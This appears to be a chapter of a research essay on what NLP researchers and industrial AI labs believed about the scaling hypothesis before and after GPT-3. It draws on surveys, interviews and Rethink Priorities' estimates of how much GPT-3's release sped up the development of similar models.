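Other researchers shared Michael's lack of interest. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers, about two thirds of them academics, for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). The interviewees described a cycle. After an important paper, many researchers rush to apply its method to every task they can think of, which Gururaja and colleagues call the "exploit" phase. Once the easy results run out, people study the method's flaws or look for a new one, the "explore" phase. Most interviewees thought exploit work had low status because the ideas are obvious and likely to succeed.

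The interviewees disagreed about what kind of work scaling is. Some called it a reliable recipe for turning more resources into more useful behaviour, and one said it was "super simple" for anyone who had the hardware. Another accepted that scaling shows what is possible but considered it "a bad way to achieve our goals", because somebody would still have to find an efficient method. A minority saw scaling as exploration, citing the difficult engineering and the surprising results, and one contrasted the new abilities of recent models with the "diminishing returns" of earlier attempts. Many interviewees said that other people valued scale, but few interviewees valued it highly as a research contribution themselves.

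These interviews took place between November 2022 and May 2023. ChatGPT came out just as they began and GPT-4 before they ended, so they are mostly evidence about opinion at that time. But the interviews suggest a reason not to infer too much from how little academics published in favour of scale in 2019. An academic who expected a model a hundred times larger to do far better could not afford to train one, and colleagues might have found the idea too obvious to be worth a paper, so some who said nothing about scale may have agreed with OpenAI.

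### The 2022 survey

Michael and Bowman were both on the team that finally asked NLP researchers the question, in the NLP Community Metasurvey of May and June 2022. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, then guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree with each one. They could not give a neutral answer, but they could say that a question was badly posed or that they did not know enough. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, Michael and colleagues report results for the 327 who had published at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years.

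For the statement on scale, respondents had to assume that researchers could use all the compute and data that might come to exist this century, and judge whether "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would then be "sufficient to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Only 17 percent agreed, or about 55 people. Respondents had guessed, on average, that 47 percent would agree, which was the largest error for any statement in the survey.

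| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can practically solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should make more use of fields such as cognitive science | 82% | 53% |
| Some model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
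| Tests that use only text can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |

The statement about scale is easy to disagree with. Researchers who expect larger models to solve nine of the ten most important problems in NLP have to reject it because of the tenth, as do those who think one more good idea will be needed. The team seems to have made it this strong on purpose. One member explains in *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a post about the results, that people who tested early versions of the survey pushed for wordings that others would see as controversial.

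Other answers suggest that many respondents thought scale was important but not sufficient. 57 percent agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards general intelligence. Even if that group includes everyone who agreed with the statement about scale, about 40 percent of respondents thought large models were real progress but would not be enough, which is close to the weak scaling hypothesis.

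Some researchers doubted scale without believing that linguistic structure was necessary. Half the respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar trees, would be necessary for some important problems, and 17 percent thought existing methods were enough. At least a third therefore accepted neither view. They presumably expected new methods that were not based on linguistic theory.

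#### Whether a model could understand

Respondents were almost evenly split on understanding, with 51 percent agreeing that "some generative model trained only on text" could, with enough data and computation, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The statement concerns what is possible in principle, so someone could agree with it and still think that GPT-3 understood nothing. Michael and colleagues left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use whatever definition they thought the field should adopt.

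Agreement rose to 67 percent for a model that also learned from images or other non-text data. So at least 16 percent of respondents thought text alone was not enough but text combined with other data might be, which is roughly Bender and Koller's position. About a third rejected both statements.

People who thought a model trained on text could understand language were more likely to think that scaling would solve the field's problems and less likely to think the field focused on it too much. The correlations were modest, at 0.30 and −0.35, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect correlation. Enthusiasm for scale was the largest cluster of opinion the team found, but it accounted for only 12 percent of the variation in answers.

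#### Who answered, and how well they guessed

The 327 respondents were about 5 percent of the 6,323 people who met the publication requirement. Nearly three quarters of the respondents were academics, and 37 percent had heard about the survey on Twitter. The United States accounted for 58 percent of respondents but only 35 percent of ACL members, while Asia and the Pacific accounted for 8 percent of respondents and 26 percent of members.

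Americans were overrepresented in the survey, which affects the results. In the United States, 61 percent of respondents thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31 percent in Europe. Weighting American respondents by their share of ACL's membership would lower the overall figure from 51 to about 46 percent. The 17 percent who had faith in existing techniques might also shrink a little, since the two opinions were correlated. The survey is weak evidence of opinion in the industrial labs, because many of the people who built the largest models did not publish at ACL venues.

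The guesses are a reason for caution about researchers' accounts of what their field believed. When Bowman describes the field's background assumption in 2019, he is estimating what his colleagues thought, and in 2022 his colleagues' estimates of this kind were off by 30 points. The error may be less serious than it sounds, because people with no idea tend to guess near the middle, and the average guess on scale was close to 50 percent. But it shows that researchers could talk about scale constantly for two years without knowing what most of them believed about it.

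### From 2022 back to 2019

The 2022 survey gives some evidence about opinion in 2019, because about four fifths of its respondents had published their first NLP research by then. Only 17 percent accepted the strong statement in 2022, and the share in 2019 was probably smaller. Since then, respondents had seen GPT-3 and PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google announced in April 2022, and both gave them new reasons to believe in scale. The phrase "existing techniques" had also broadened by 2022 and could include few-shot prompting on very large models and training on human ratings, so the same statement would have been harder to accept in 2019.

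Two other changes could have lowered the 2022 figure. Some believers had left for companies where they no longer published at academic conferences. Opinion had also hardened after GPT-3 and the stochastic parrots paper, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that people may have used their answers to show which camp they belonged to. Someone who would have had no strong view on the statement in 2019 might have firmly rejected it in 2022. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student who took the survey at his first conference, told Quanta Magazine that he considered people who expected scaling to produce general intelligence the "completely crazy side" of the field, and that he dismissed them until ChatGPT came out.

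Probably well under a fifth of academic NLP researchers believed in 2019 that larger versions of existing models would be enough. The number who expected scale to be a large part of the answer is much harder to estimate. It may have been substantial, since Michael was one of them and had no reason to publicize that view.

### What the industrial labs were building

In 2020 Branwen claimed in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the big labs did not believe in scale either. DeepMind and Google's in-house research group, Google Brain, had the money, computers and staff to build something like GPT-3 but, according to Branwen, lacked the conviction of Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI. Branwen called Google Brain "entirely too practical and short-term focused" and thought DeepMind's approach, based on the weak hypothesis, would probably take another decade or two. Branwen considered Facebook's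 lab uninterested and was unsure about Chinese companies.

This seems at first to conflict with what companies were doing. Several trained models larger than GPT-2 in the year before GPT-3, and Google trained an enormous one just after it.

| Model | Company | Announced | Parameters | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion | Showing how to train a very large model on Nvidia's chips |
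| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | Many language tasks, each treated as turning one text into another |
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | Conversation |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | Writing, summarizing and answering questions |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | Predicting text in general |
| GShard | Google | June 2020 | 600 billion | Translating 100 languages into English |

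GShard's 600 billion parameters are not comparable with GPT-3's 175 billion. GShard is a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each word through only a few of the network's many parts, while GPT-3 is dense and uses all its parameters for every word. GShard therefore needs far less computation than its size suggests. It appeared a month after GPT-3, but it was too large a project to have been a response, so it is still evidence of what Google was willing to build before GPT-3.

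#### Products or general intelligence

None of these companies needed the strong scaling hypothesis to justify its model. Nvidia sells chips for training large networks. Google had a translation service and Microsoft sold office software, and both products would benefit from a model that made somewhat fewer mistakes. Branwen explained GShard this way, saying Google expected to use it or something like it in Google Translate. A company could pay for any model in the table because it believed larger models score better, which hardly anyone disputed.

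Spending would be better evidence of belief in the strong hypothesis if a company had trained a very large general-purpose model with no product in mind, then started on one ten times larger. Branwen looked for signs of this after GPT-3 and found none. By late October 2020, five months after GPT-3 was announced, no other dense model had passed Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters.

But OpenAI took 15 months to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so a competitor that started work on the day GPT-3 was announced would probably have had nothing to show five months later, in October. Branwen's other evidence was the disdain for scaling on Twitter, which is a poor guide to what a company's managers are planning.

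However, Bender told Quanta Magazine that when Gebru first contacted her about the risks of large models, people around Gebru at Google were constantly saying that OpenAI's model was bigger and that they had to make theirs bigger. This account is second-hand, describes the period after GPT-3, and seems to reflect rivalry more than a theory of intelligence. But it strongly suggests that at least some people at Google cared about scale in 2020.

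Opinions also differed within labs. *The Scaling Hypothesis* lists Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, among the few people who had foreseen in 2010 how far large neural networks would go. At Google Brain, Branwen made an exception for Quoc Le's group, which "occasionally surprises you".

#### OpenAI's own doubts

People usually credit only OpenAI with believing the strong hypothesis before GPT-3, and some of its leaders did talk that way. In the summer of 2019, Sutskever compared neural networks to alchemy, saying that with enough computation and data they would "do amazing things".

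Branwen's own account of OpenAI's strategy, however, makes the company's spending harder to interpret. OpenAI was much smaller than DeepMind and had no rich parent company, so it could not hope to win by copying DeepMind's approach. If it bet on scale and lost, it would be no worse off than if it had never tried. A company in that position might rationally bet on an idea it considered rather unlikely to work.

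Some of OpenAI's staff seem to have been surprised as well. Greg Brockman, another of the company's founders, said of its program for playing the video game Dota 2, "We kept waiting to hit a wall." Brown and colleagues also expected pure text prediction to hit limits. It is unclear how many people even at OpenAI held the strong hypothesis and how many just thought the next model was worth building.

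#### Branwen's forecast

Branwen was also unsure about scaling before GPT-3. Based on the results from Megatron-LM, T5, Meena and Turing-NLG, Branwen concluded that the scaling curves seemed to have started to bend, and expected that going beyond about 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. GPT-3 had nearly twice that many parameters, and the curves had not bent.

Bisk and colleagues had drawn much the same conclusion from several of the same models, although they were arguing against relying on scale and Branwen soon became one of its best-known advocates. In early 2020, the evidence evidently looked like diminishing returns to people on both sides. Branwen had read the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published that January, but still expected scaling to run into trouble.

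Sorting people into believers and skeptics before GPT-3 is misleading. Branwen had found the scaling hypothesis more plausible every year since 2010 and was still surprised by GPT-3. When asked in the essay's imaginary dialogue whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did, Branwen answers, "Not that I know of."

### Opinion in 2025

The next large poll concerned general intelligence and covered the whole field of AI. It was part of a March 2025 report by 24 experienced researchers, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 people surveyed, two thirds were academics and about a fifth worked in company research groups. According to The Decoder, 76 percent thought that scaling up existing systems was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general intelligence.

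Far fewer than 475 people may have answered that question, because respondents chose which topics to be asked about. About 55 percent chose reasoning, for example, and 31 percent chose robots and other AI with a physical body. People who cared about a topic were probably more likely to choose it.

AAAI asked respondents who chose reasoning what share of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning methods such as logic and explicit rules. Nearly 62 percent said at least half, which is in line with Marcus's views. This may partly reflect the society's membership, since many members have worked on such methods for decades.

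Company leaders were more optimistic at the time. Fortune (2025) contrasted the researchers' doubts with a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that systems pointing to general intelligence were "coming into view". Amodei, one of the people Branwen had named in 2020, was by then running Anthropic and said general intelligence might arrive as early as 2026.

In both 2022 and 2025, most of the researchers who answered the polls doubted that scale alone would be enough. The 17 percent in 2022 and the 24 percent who did not call success unlikely in 2025 do not show that belief in scale grew, because the first figure is about problems in NLP, the second is about general intelligence, and the two polls reached different people. The 2025 poll also predates the mathematical proofs of 2026, which may well have changed some minds.

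The 2025 question was about scaling up the approaches of the time, so a respondent could call success unlikely and still expect general intelligence within a few years, if they also expected the labs to keep inventing better ways to train their models.

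## Whether skepticism would have slowed adoption without GPT-3

In 2022, two years after GPT-3, most NLP researchers still rejected the strong claim about scale, yet companies kept training larger models. The skeptics may never have had much influence over those companies, or they might have had some if OpenAI had not already shown what a very large model could do.

OpenAI kept quiet about GPT-3 for a few months after training it. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a set of case studies by Ben Cottier, estimates that the company could have published four months sooner, and that it waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. If OpenAI had never published, the effect on adoption would have depended on what about GPT-3 changed people's minds, and on how soon another company would have built something similar.

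### A disappointing paper

OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 without the blog post that usually accompanied its important results. Its staff had tried to avoid hype in writing the paper, and it drew little attention. Two years later, Gwern Branwen recalled "much scoffing" at the waste of training a model over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 for moderately better scores.

Branwen's example of the prevailing opinion was a review by nostalgebraist (2020) called *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. The blogger, an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, thought that model had been a real advance because few people had known how much a transformer gains from size. In the blogger's view, everyone knew this by 2020, so GPT-3 only showed the same thing at a larger scale. The model also didn't seem to learn much from the examples in its prompt. In one graph, its score on a set of language tests rose from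 zero examples to one, then stayed nearly flat as more were added.

In the comments, one reader objected that OpenAI had predicted larger models would be more capable and had now confirmed it. Nostalgebraist replied that the average score hid large differences between tests. On many of them, improvement had nearly stopped by 175 billion parameters, with GPT-3 still well behind fine-tuned models. The blogger added that in practical work, spending a few days labelling data for one's own problem usually gave better results than any method that didn't use such data.

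This reception is ambiguous evidence about what would have happened without GPT-3. Some readers were unimpressed because the model did worse than they had hoped, and they might have advised a company against building a bigger one. Others were unimpressed because they had never doubted that a bigger model would do better, so they needed no demonstration. Nostalgebraist had both reactions in the same review.

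The GPT-3 paper alone persuaded some people. Andrej Karpathy, who led AI at Tesla, says it made him realize his field had changed. Around 2011, he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger, because progress depended on better algorithms. In the GPT-3 paper, he saw that simply training a larger version of a system could make it better at many practical tasks.

Most people became interested only after they saw the model at work. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their peak until 11 July, then reached the peak in the week of 19 July. Users in OpenAI's private trial had started posting their results on Twitter, and the most popular posts showed GPT-3 writing working computer code. By 29 July, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was covering "all the buzz" in a double-length podcast episode (Chen and Chokshi (2020), in *16 Minutes on the News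 #37*). In December, the machine learning conference NeurIPS gave the GPT-3 paper a best-paper award.

### What researchers saw when they tried it

Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania told Quanta Magazine that he got early access to GPT-3 and gave it the problems his recent doctoral students had written dissertations about. He has called the experience a "career-existential crisis". GPT-3 seemed to do many of the field's classic tasks at the first attempt, including ones he had worked on throughout his career, and he thought he could now reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years.

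Potts planned to show his colleagues at Stanford that GPT-3 had only memorized things. Someone in his group had access to the model, and Potts tried several times to make it fail on logic questions. He then had to admit to the group that it was "definitely much more than a party trick".

Yejin Choi was more measured. Much of the common-sense knowledge she got out of GPT-3 was wrong, but she rated GPT-3 about two-thirds good and GPT-2 near zero, and found the difference exciting. Nazneen Rajani noticed that GPT-3 generated text saying women should not be allowed to vote, but she was astonished that she could teach it a completely new task in three or four lines of ordinary English.

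The interviewees were recalling events from about five years earlier, and Quanta chose whom to interview. But Callison-Burch and Potts are better witnesses than most, because each tested GPT-3 on something he knew well, and Potts expected it to fail. They also learned something the paper's tables did not show them, because a professor can judge the difficulty of a former student's dissertation much better than most people can interpret a score of 71 percent on a quiz.

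Julian Michael thought GPT-3 did more than BERT to change research in practice, but he also gave a less flattering reason for the strong reaction to it. He called it "more visceral" than BERT, because people respond strongly to any machine that produces language. Users had credited even ELIZA, a simple chatbot, with understanding. Some of the excitement in July 2020 probably had the same cause, especially among people who only saw other users' best results on Twitter.

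Using GPT-3 did not persuade every skeptic, either. Anna Rogers had considered making another benchmark but no longer saw the point, since testing GPT-3 on it would be "product testing for free". A year after the demonstrations, nostalgebraist was still warning that larger models might disappoint. Bender's objection was never mainly about performance, so good performance gave her little reason to drop it. The demonstrations mostly changed the minds of people who had doubted what a larger model could do.

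### ChatGPT as a second demonstration

ChatGPT had a much wider effect when OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. According to Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, many of the problems NLP researchers were working on disappeared in a day. At a major NLP conference a week later, he heard someone ask whether it would be the last. McCoy said researchers were used to a competitor finishing a project before them, but ChatGPT had ended whole types of research.

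Rajani had just given a keynote at that conference when her manager at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked for an urgent call. The company had dismissed some of its research team, and the rest would have to help build large models or turn them into something like ChatGPT. Until then, she and her colleagues had mostly chosen their own research.

Callison-Burch had not predicted ChatGPT, but he felt prepared because he had already been through the same thing with GPT-3. Dugan remembers GPT-3 as almost a secret, one he could amaze anyone with by showing it to them on his laptop. So a fairly small group saw what the technology could do in 2020, two years before nearly everyone else.

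GPT-3 was not enough to change the field. For two years, many academics knew about it, and some had used it, but they kept working on their own projects. GPT-2, an earlier and weaker demonstration, had changed even less.

### How early GPT-3 came

If GPT-3 arrived only slightly earlier than a similar model otherwise would have, hiding it would have delayed adoption only slightly. Cottier combined three estimates to try to determine when people would otherwise have expected a model trained with as much computation as GPT-3, about 3 × 10^23 operations.

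| Basis of the estimate | Months after May 2020 | Weight | Contribution in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average trend in training computation | 25 | 30% | 7.5 |
| The same trend, adjusted for unusually large models | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| The opinion of one researcher at an AI safety lab | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Weighted average | | | 10.9 |

The 25 months in the first row is a weighted average of five estimates. Cottier fitted trend lines to different sets of earlier AI models and extended each line until it reached the amount of computation used for GPT-3. The lines met that level 9, 17, 22, 33 and 75 months after GPT-3 actually appeared, and he gave the most weight to the 17-month estimate.

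These lines predict a typical notable model, but GPT-3 was the most expensive of its time. Cottier noted that some models used about ten times as much computation as the trend predicted, so for the second row he looked for the date when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's computation. That date was late July 2020, so by this measure GPT-3 was hardly early.

The total is about 11 months, with a 90 percent range of 5 to 17, which is too narrow. Cottier used the standard deviation of four of the five trend results, 10 months, as the 90 percent margin for all three estimates, but one standard deviation either side of the mean covers only about 68 percent of a normal distribution. Correcting this alone widens the final range to roughly 1 to 21 months. It should be wider still because, as Cottier acknowledges, the first two estimates use the same data.

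The 11-month figure also depends heavily on the weights. The first two rows differ by almost two years, and Cottier gave half the total weight to the second because he thought it came closer to the quantity he wanted, although he considered it less rigorous. That is a reasonable judgement, but someone who chose different weights could defend almost any answer between a few months and two years.

The models that companies announced before GPT-3 allow a rough check. The largest dense model had 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019 and 17 billion in February 2020, about double in six months. At that pace, the largest model would have reached 175 billion parameters in the autumn of 2021, about 16 months after GPT-3. This extrapolates a long way from very few models, and a larger model does not always use proportionally more computation, but it suggests a delay of the same order.

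### How much it sped up DeepMind and Google

Cottier's second estimate is more relevant to adoption. His best guess is that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 18 months.

Cottier started from the 11 months and reduced the figure by intuition, because interest in pretrained language models had been growing at the top companies since 2018 and they might have reached that point sooner than the trend lines implied. He had also asked Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked with models such as BERT, whether GPT-3 had surprised leading researchers, and Turc thought it was impressive engineering but not surprising. He made the range wide because he knew almost nothing about the two companies' plans. The estimate is best read as an informed guess that the effect was real and probably lasted less than two years.

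His case studies give a more useful reason to think the demonstration mattered. Rethink Priorities reports that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3. They seemed not to realize how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve with size. Cottier also ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing time and free software.

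*The Scaling Hypothesis* supports this with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's remark that the only secret worth keeping about the atomic bomb was that it was possible. Wiener reasoned that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is about halfway to finding it. The scaling laws of January 2020 had predicted that language models would keep improving up to GPT-3's size, and GPT-3 showed that they did. Cottier estimates that its final training run cost $12 million and that computing for the whole project cost $49 million. A manager would approve such a sum more readily after a competitor had shown that the money would not be wasted.

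### What other companies were doing anyway

Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that people at DeepMind had started scaling up language models for AI safety research soon after he arrived. That was more than half a year before the GPT-3 paper. He also said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

According to this statement, DeepMind would have built larger language models without GPT-3, but might have built them more slowly or stopped at a smaller size. DeepMind's effort was also not wholly independent of OpenAI at the start, since GPT-2 was already public and Irving had just come from OpenAI.

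Google was closer to GPT-3's scale in compute than in parameters. According to Cottier's data, training Meena, the chatbot that Google announced in January 2020, took about 1.1 × 10^23 operations. This is more than a third of what GPT-3 used, although Meena had only 2.6 billion parameters. Google therefore did not need a change of philosophy to use three times as much compute. Turc thought somebody would inevitably reach GPT-3's scale and said that Google clearly had the resources to do it first, but was unsure whether Google would have made it a priority.

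OpenAI's staff worried about being overtaken. A senior employee recalled that the months of delay were tense because another company might have published first, which would have been a serious setback. In fact, nobody was that close. The first comparable model from another company was HyperCLOVA, which the South Korean company Naver announced a year after GPT-3.

In the remarks Cottier quotes, neither Irving nor Turc says that academic criticism held their companies back. Turc's doubt was about Google's priorities. Google went on building large models after its dispute with Gebru over the stochastic parrots paper. The skepticism that could have slowed industry came mostly from its own managers, most of whom could prefer a project with a clearer use without relying on Bender and Koller's theory of meaning.

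### Two forecasts of an arms race

In the summer of 2020, people impressed by GPT-3 made opposite predictions about how other companies would respond. The researcher Andy Jones wrote *Are we in an AI overhang?* that July. He used "overhang" to mean a period when people can already build something far more powerful than anything that exists but have not realized it. He thought GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months".

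Branwen believed in scale at least as strongly but expected most organizations to ignore the lesson. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen wrote that few were likely to change their research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Branwen thought competitors would not admit their mistake until it was too late to overtake OpenAI.

Branwen seemed to be right at first, since by late October 2020 no company had announced a new dense model larger than Turing-NLG. Nine months after his post, Jones conceded that he had expected far too much. He had also assumed that other people would react to GPT-3 as strongly as he did, but he knew nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it.

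The silence was misleading, however. In November and December 2020, just after Branwen's count, DeepMind trained Gopher, a dense model with 280 billion parameters, but didn't announce it until a year later. Outsiders who judged DeepMind's convictions by its announcements were therefore a year out of date. Rethink Priorities counts Gopher as a better model than GPT-3, produced seven months after the GPT-3 paper.

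By May 2022, Branwen was describing both DeepMind and Google Brain as prioritizing scaling. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen also asks whether GPT-3 would start an arms race for much larger systems that combine text, images, video and planning. Branwen added the answer "Roughly, yes" to the essay in October 2025.

Jones correctly predicted that companies would build larger models, but they did so more slowly than he expected. Gopher used less than twice as much computation as GPT-3, and PaLM, which Google announced almost two years after GPT-3, had about three times as many parameters. Companies first caught up with GPT-3 and only later went much further. That looks more like ordinary competition than like companies suddenly accepting the strong scaling hypothesis.

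Bender relayed Gebru's account of colleagues at Google who wanted to outdo OpenAI's model. They could not have tried to outdo a model that OpenAI had kept secret, so the account is evidence that revealing GPT-3 mattered. But Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were already breaking each other's size records before GPT-3. Without it, employees would probably have wanted to outdo a smaller model, and the race would have continued in smaller steps.

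### Who would have waited, and for how long

#### Academics

Without GPT-3, skepticism would probably have lasted longest among academics, since even GPT-3 did not end it there. But academics had adopted BERT within months while doubting that it understood anything. To adopt a model, they needed it to be useful and available, but they did not need to believe in scale.

GPT-3 was hard to access. Bowman told Quanta Magazine that other researchers frowned on papers mainly about it because it was a private product that people had to pay to use. Critics called such work "API science", after the interface through which OpenAI sold access, and said nobody could reproduce it. Others answered that researchers had to study the most capable model, whoever owned it.

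Few academics could build a model like GPT-3. Cottier was 85 percent confident that no university had produced a comparable one by itself in the two years after GPT-3. Researchers could first apply for a copy of such a model in May 2022, when Meta released OPT-175B, which it had built to replicate GPT-3. Even someone convinced by the demonstrations in July 2020 might have had to keep working with smaller models for most of those two years.

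Without GPT-3, most academics would have kept fine-tuning models like BERT until a company offered them something clearly better. Their doubts would have affected what they studied and taught but would have had little effect on how soon the better model arrived.

#### The industrial labs

The labs would have been slower without GPT-3, probably by between a few months and a year and a half. A delay of many years is hard to believe because DeepMind had started and Google had most of what it needed. It is nearly as hard to believe that there would have been no delay, given what Irving said about the organizational push and that no comparable announcement came for a year.

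If OpenAI had kept GPT-3 secret, its own work might not have slowed much, since its staff would still have known what the model could do. They would have missed out on customers and the uses that outsiders discovered, but they could have started on the next model anyway. If OpenAI had never trained GPT-3, somebody else would have had to take the risk first, and the companies most able to afford it were the ones that Branwen thought least likely to try.

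#### Investors

Some investors backed OpenAI before GPT-3. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, when GPT-2 was OpenAI's best language model. A working product probably persuaded other investors more than a scaling law did, and Andreessen Horowitz's podcast shows that venture capitalists noticed GPT-3 within weeks of the private trial. By September 2020 Microsoft had also bought an exclusive licence to the model.

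Later estimates of ChatGPT's effect show how hard such effects are to measure. In a discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay on training models with human ratings, one participant guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as about $10 billion of extra investment, beyond whatever GPT-3 had done. It had raised OpenAI's value and started a race between Google and Microsoft. Someone replied by comparing the $10 billion with a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes it an increase of 2 to 5 percent, and guessed that this might bring general intelligence one or two weeks closer.

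Both figures are offhand guesses, and the second depends on a very broad definition of AI investment. The second also measures progress towards general intelligence, but a demonstration may have much more effect on who gets funding and how soon companies start selling products. Without GPT-3, OpenAI would have had a weaker case for raising more money in 2020 and 2021, and some of that money might have gone to work unrelated to language. There is little sign that the skeptics' arguments would have been what held investors back. Investors already had a simpler reason to hesitate, because before GPT-3 hardly anyone had seen a general-purpose language model that people would pay to use.

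#### The public

Most people had never heard of the academic dispute, and they adopted language models when a good one became free and easy to use. OpenAI made ChatGPT from a later version of GPT-3, and it could technically have done so without releasing the original. But OpenAI had spent more than two years watching customers use GPT-3, and without that experience it might have released a chatbot later or not at all.

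Other companies might have taken much longer. Google, for example, had not let the public use Meena. In May 2022 Branwen predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give people direct access to their models, and would use them behind the scenes to improve things like search results. Branwen later called this the most important wrong prediction in the essay. ChatGPT's success had frightened competitors into releasing their own models, which Branwen called a "Sputnik moment".

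The fear of bad publicity was reasonable, since GPT-3 had generated a statement to Rajani that women should not vote. This fear had more to do with the harms described in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* than with whether a text predictor can understand language. A company could be convinced that its model was capable and still withhold it from the public because of this fear.

This makes the public's adoption the hardest to put a date on in a world without GPT-3. The labs would probably have had similar models by the end of 2021. But if no lab had been willing to release one first, the public might have waited years longer, while unknowingly using the models whenever they searched the web.
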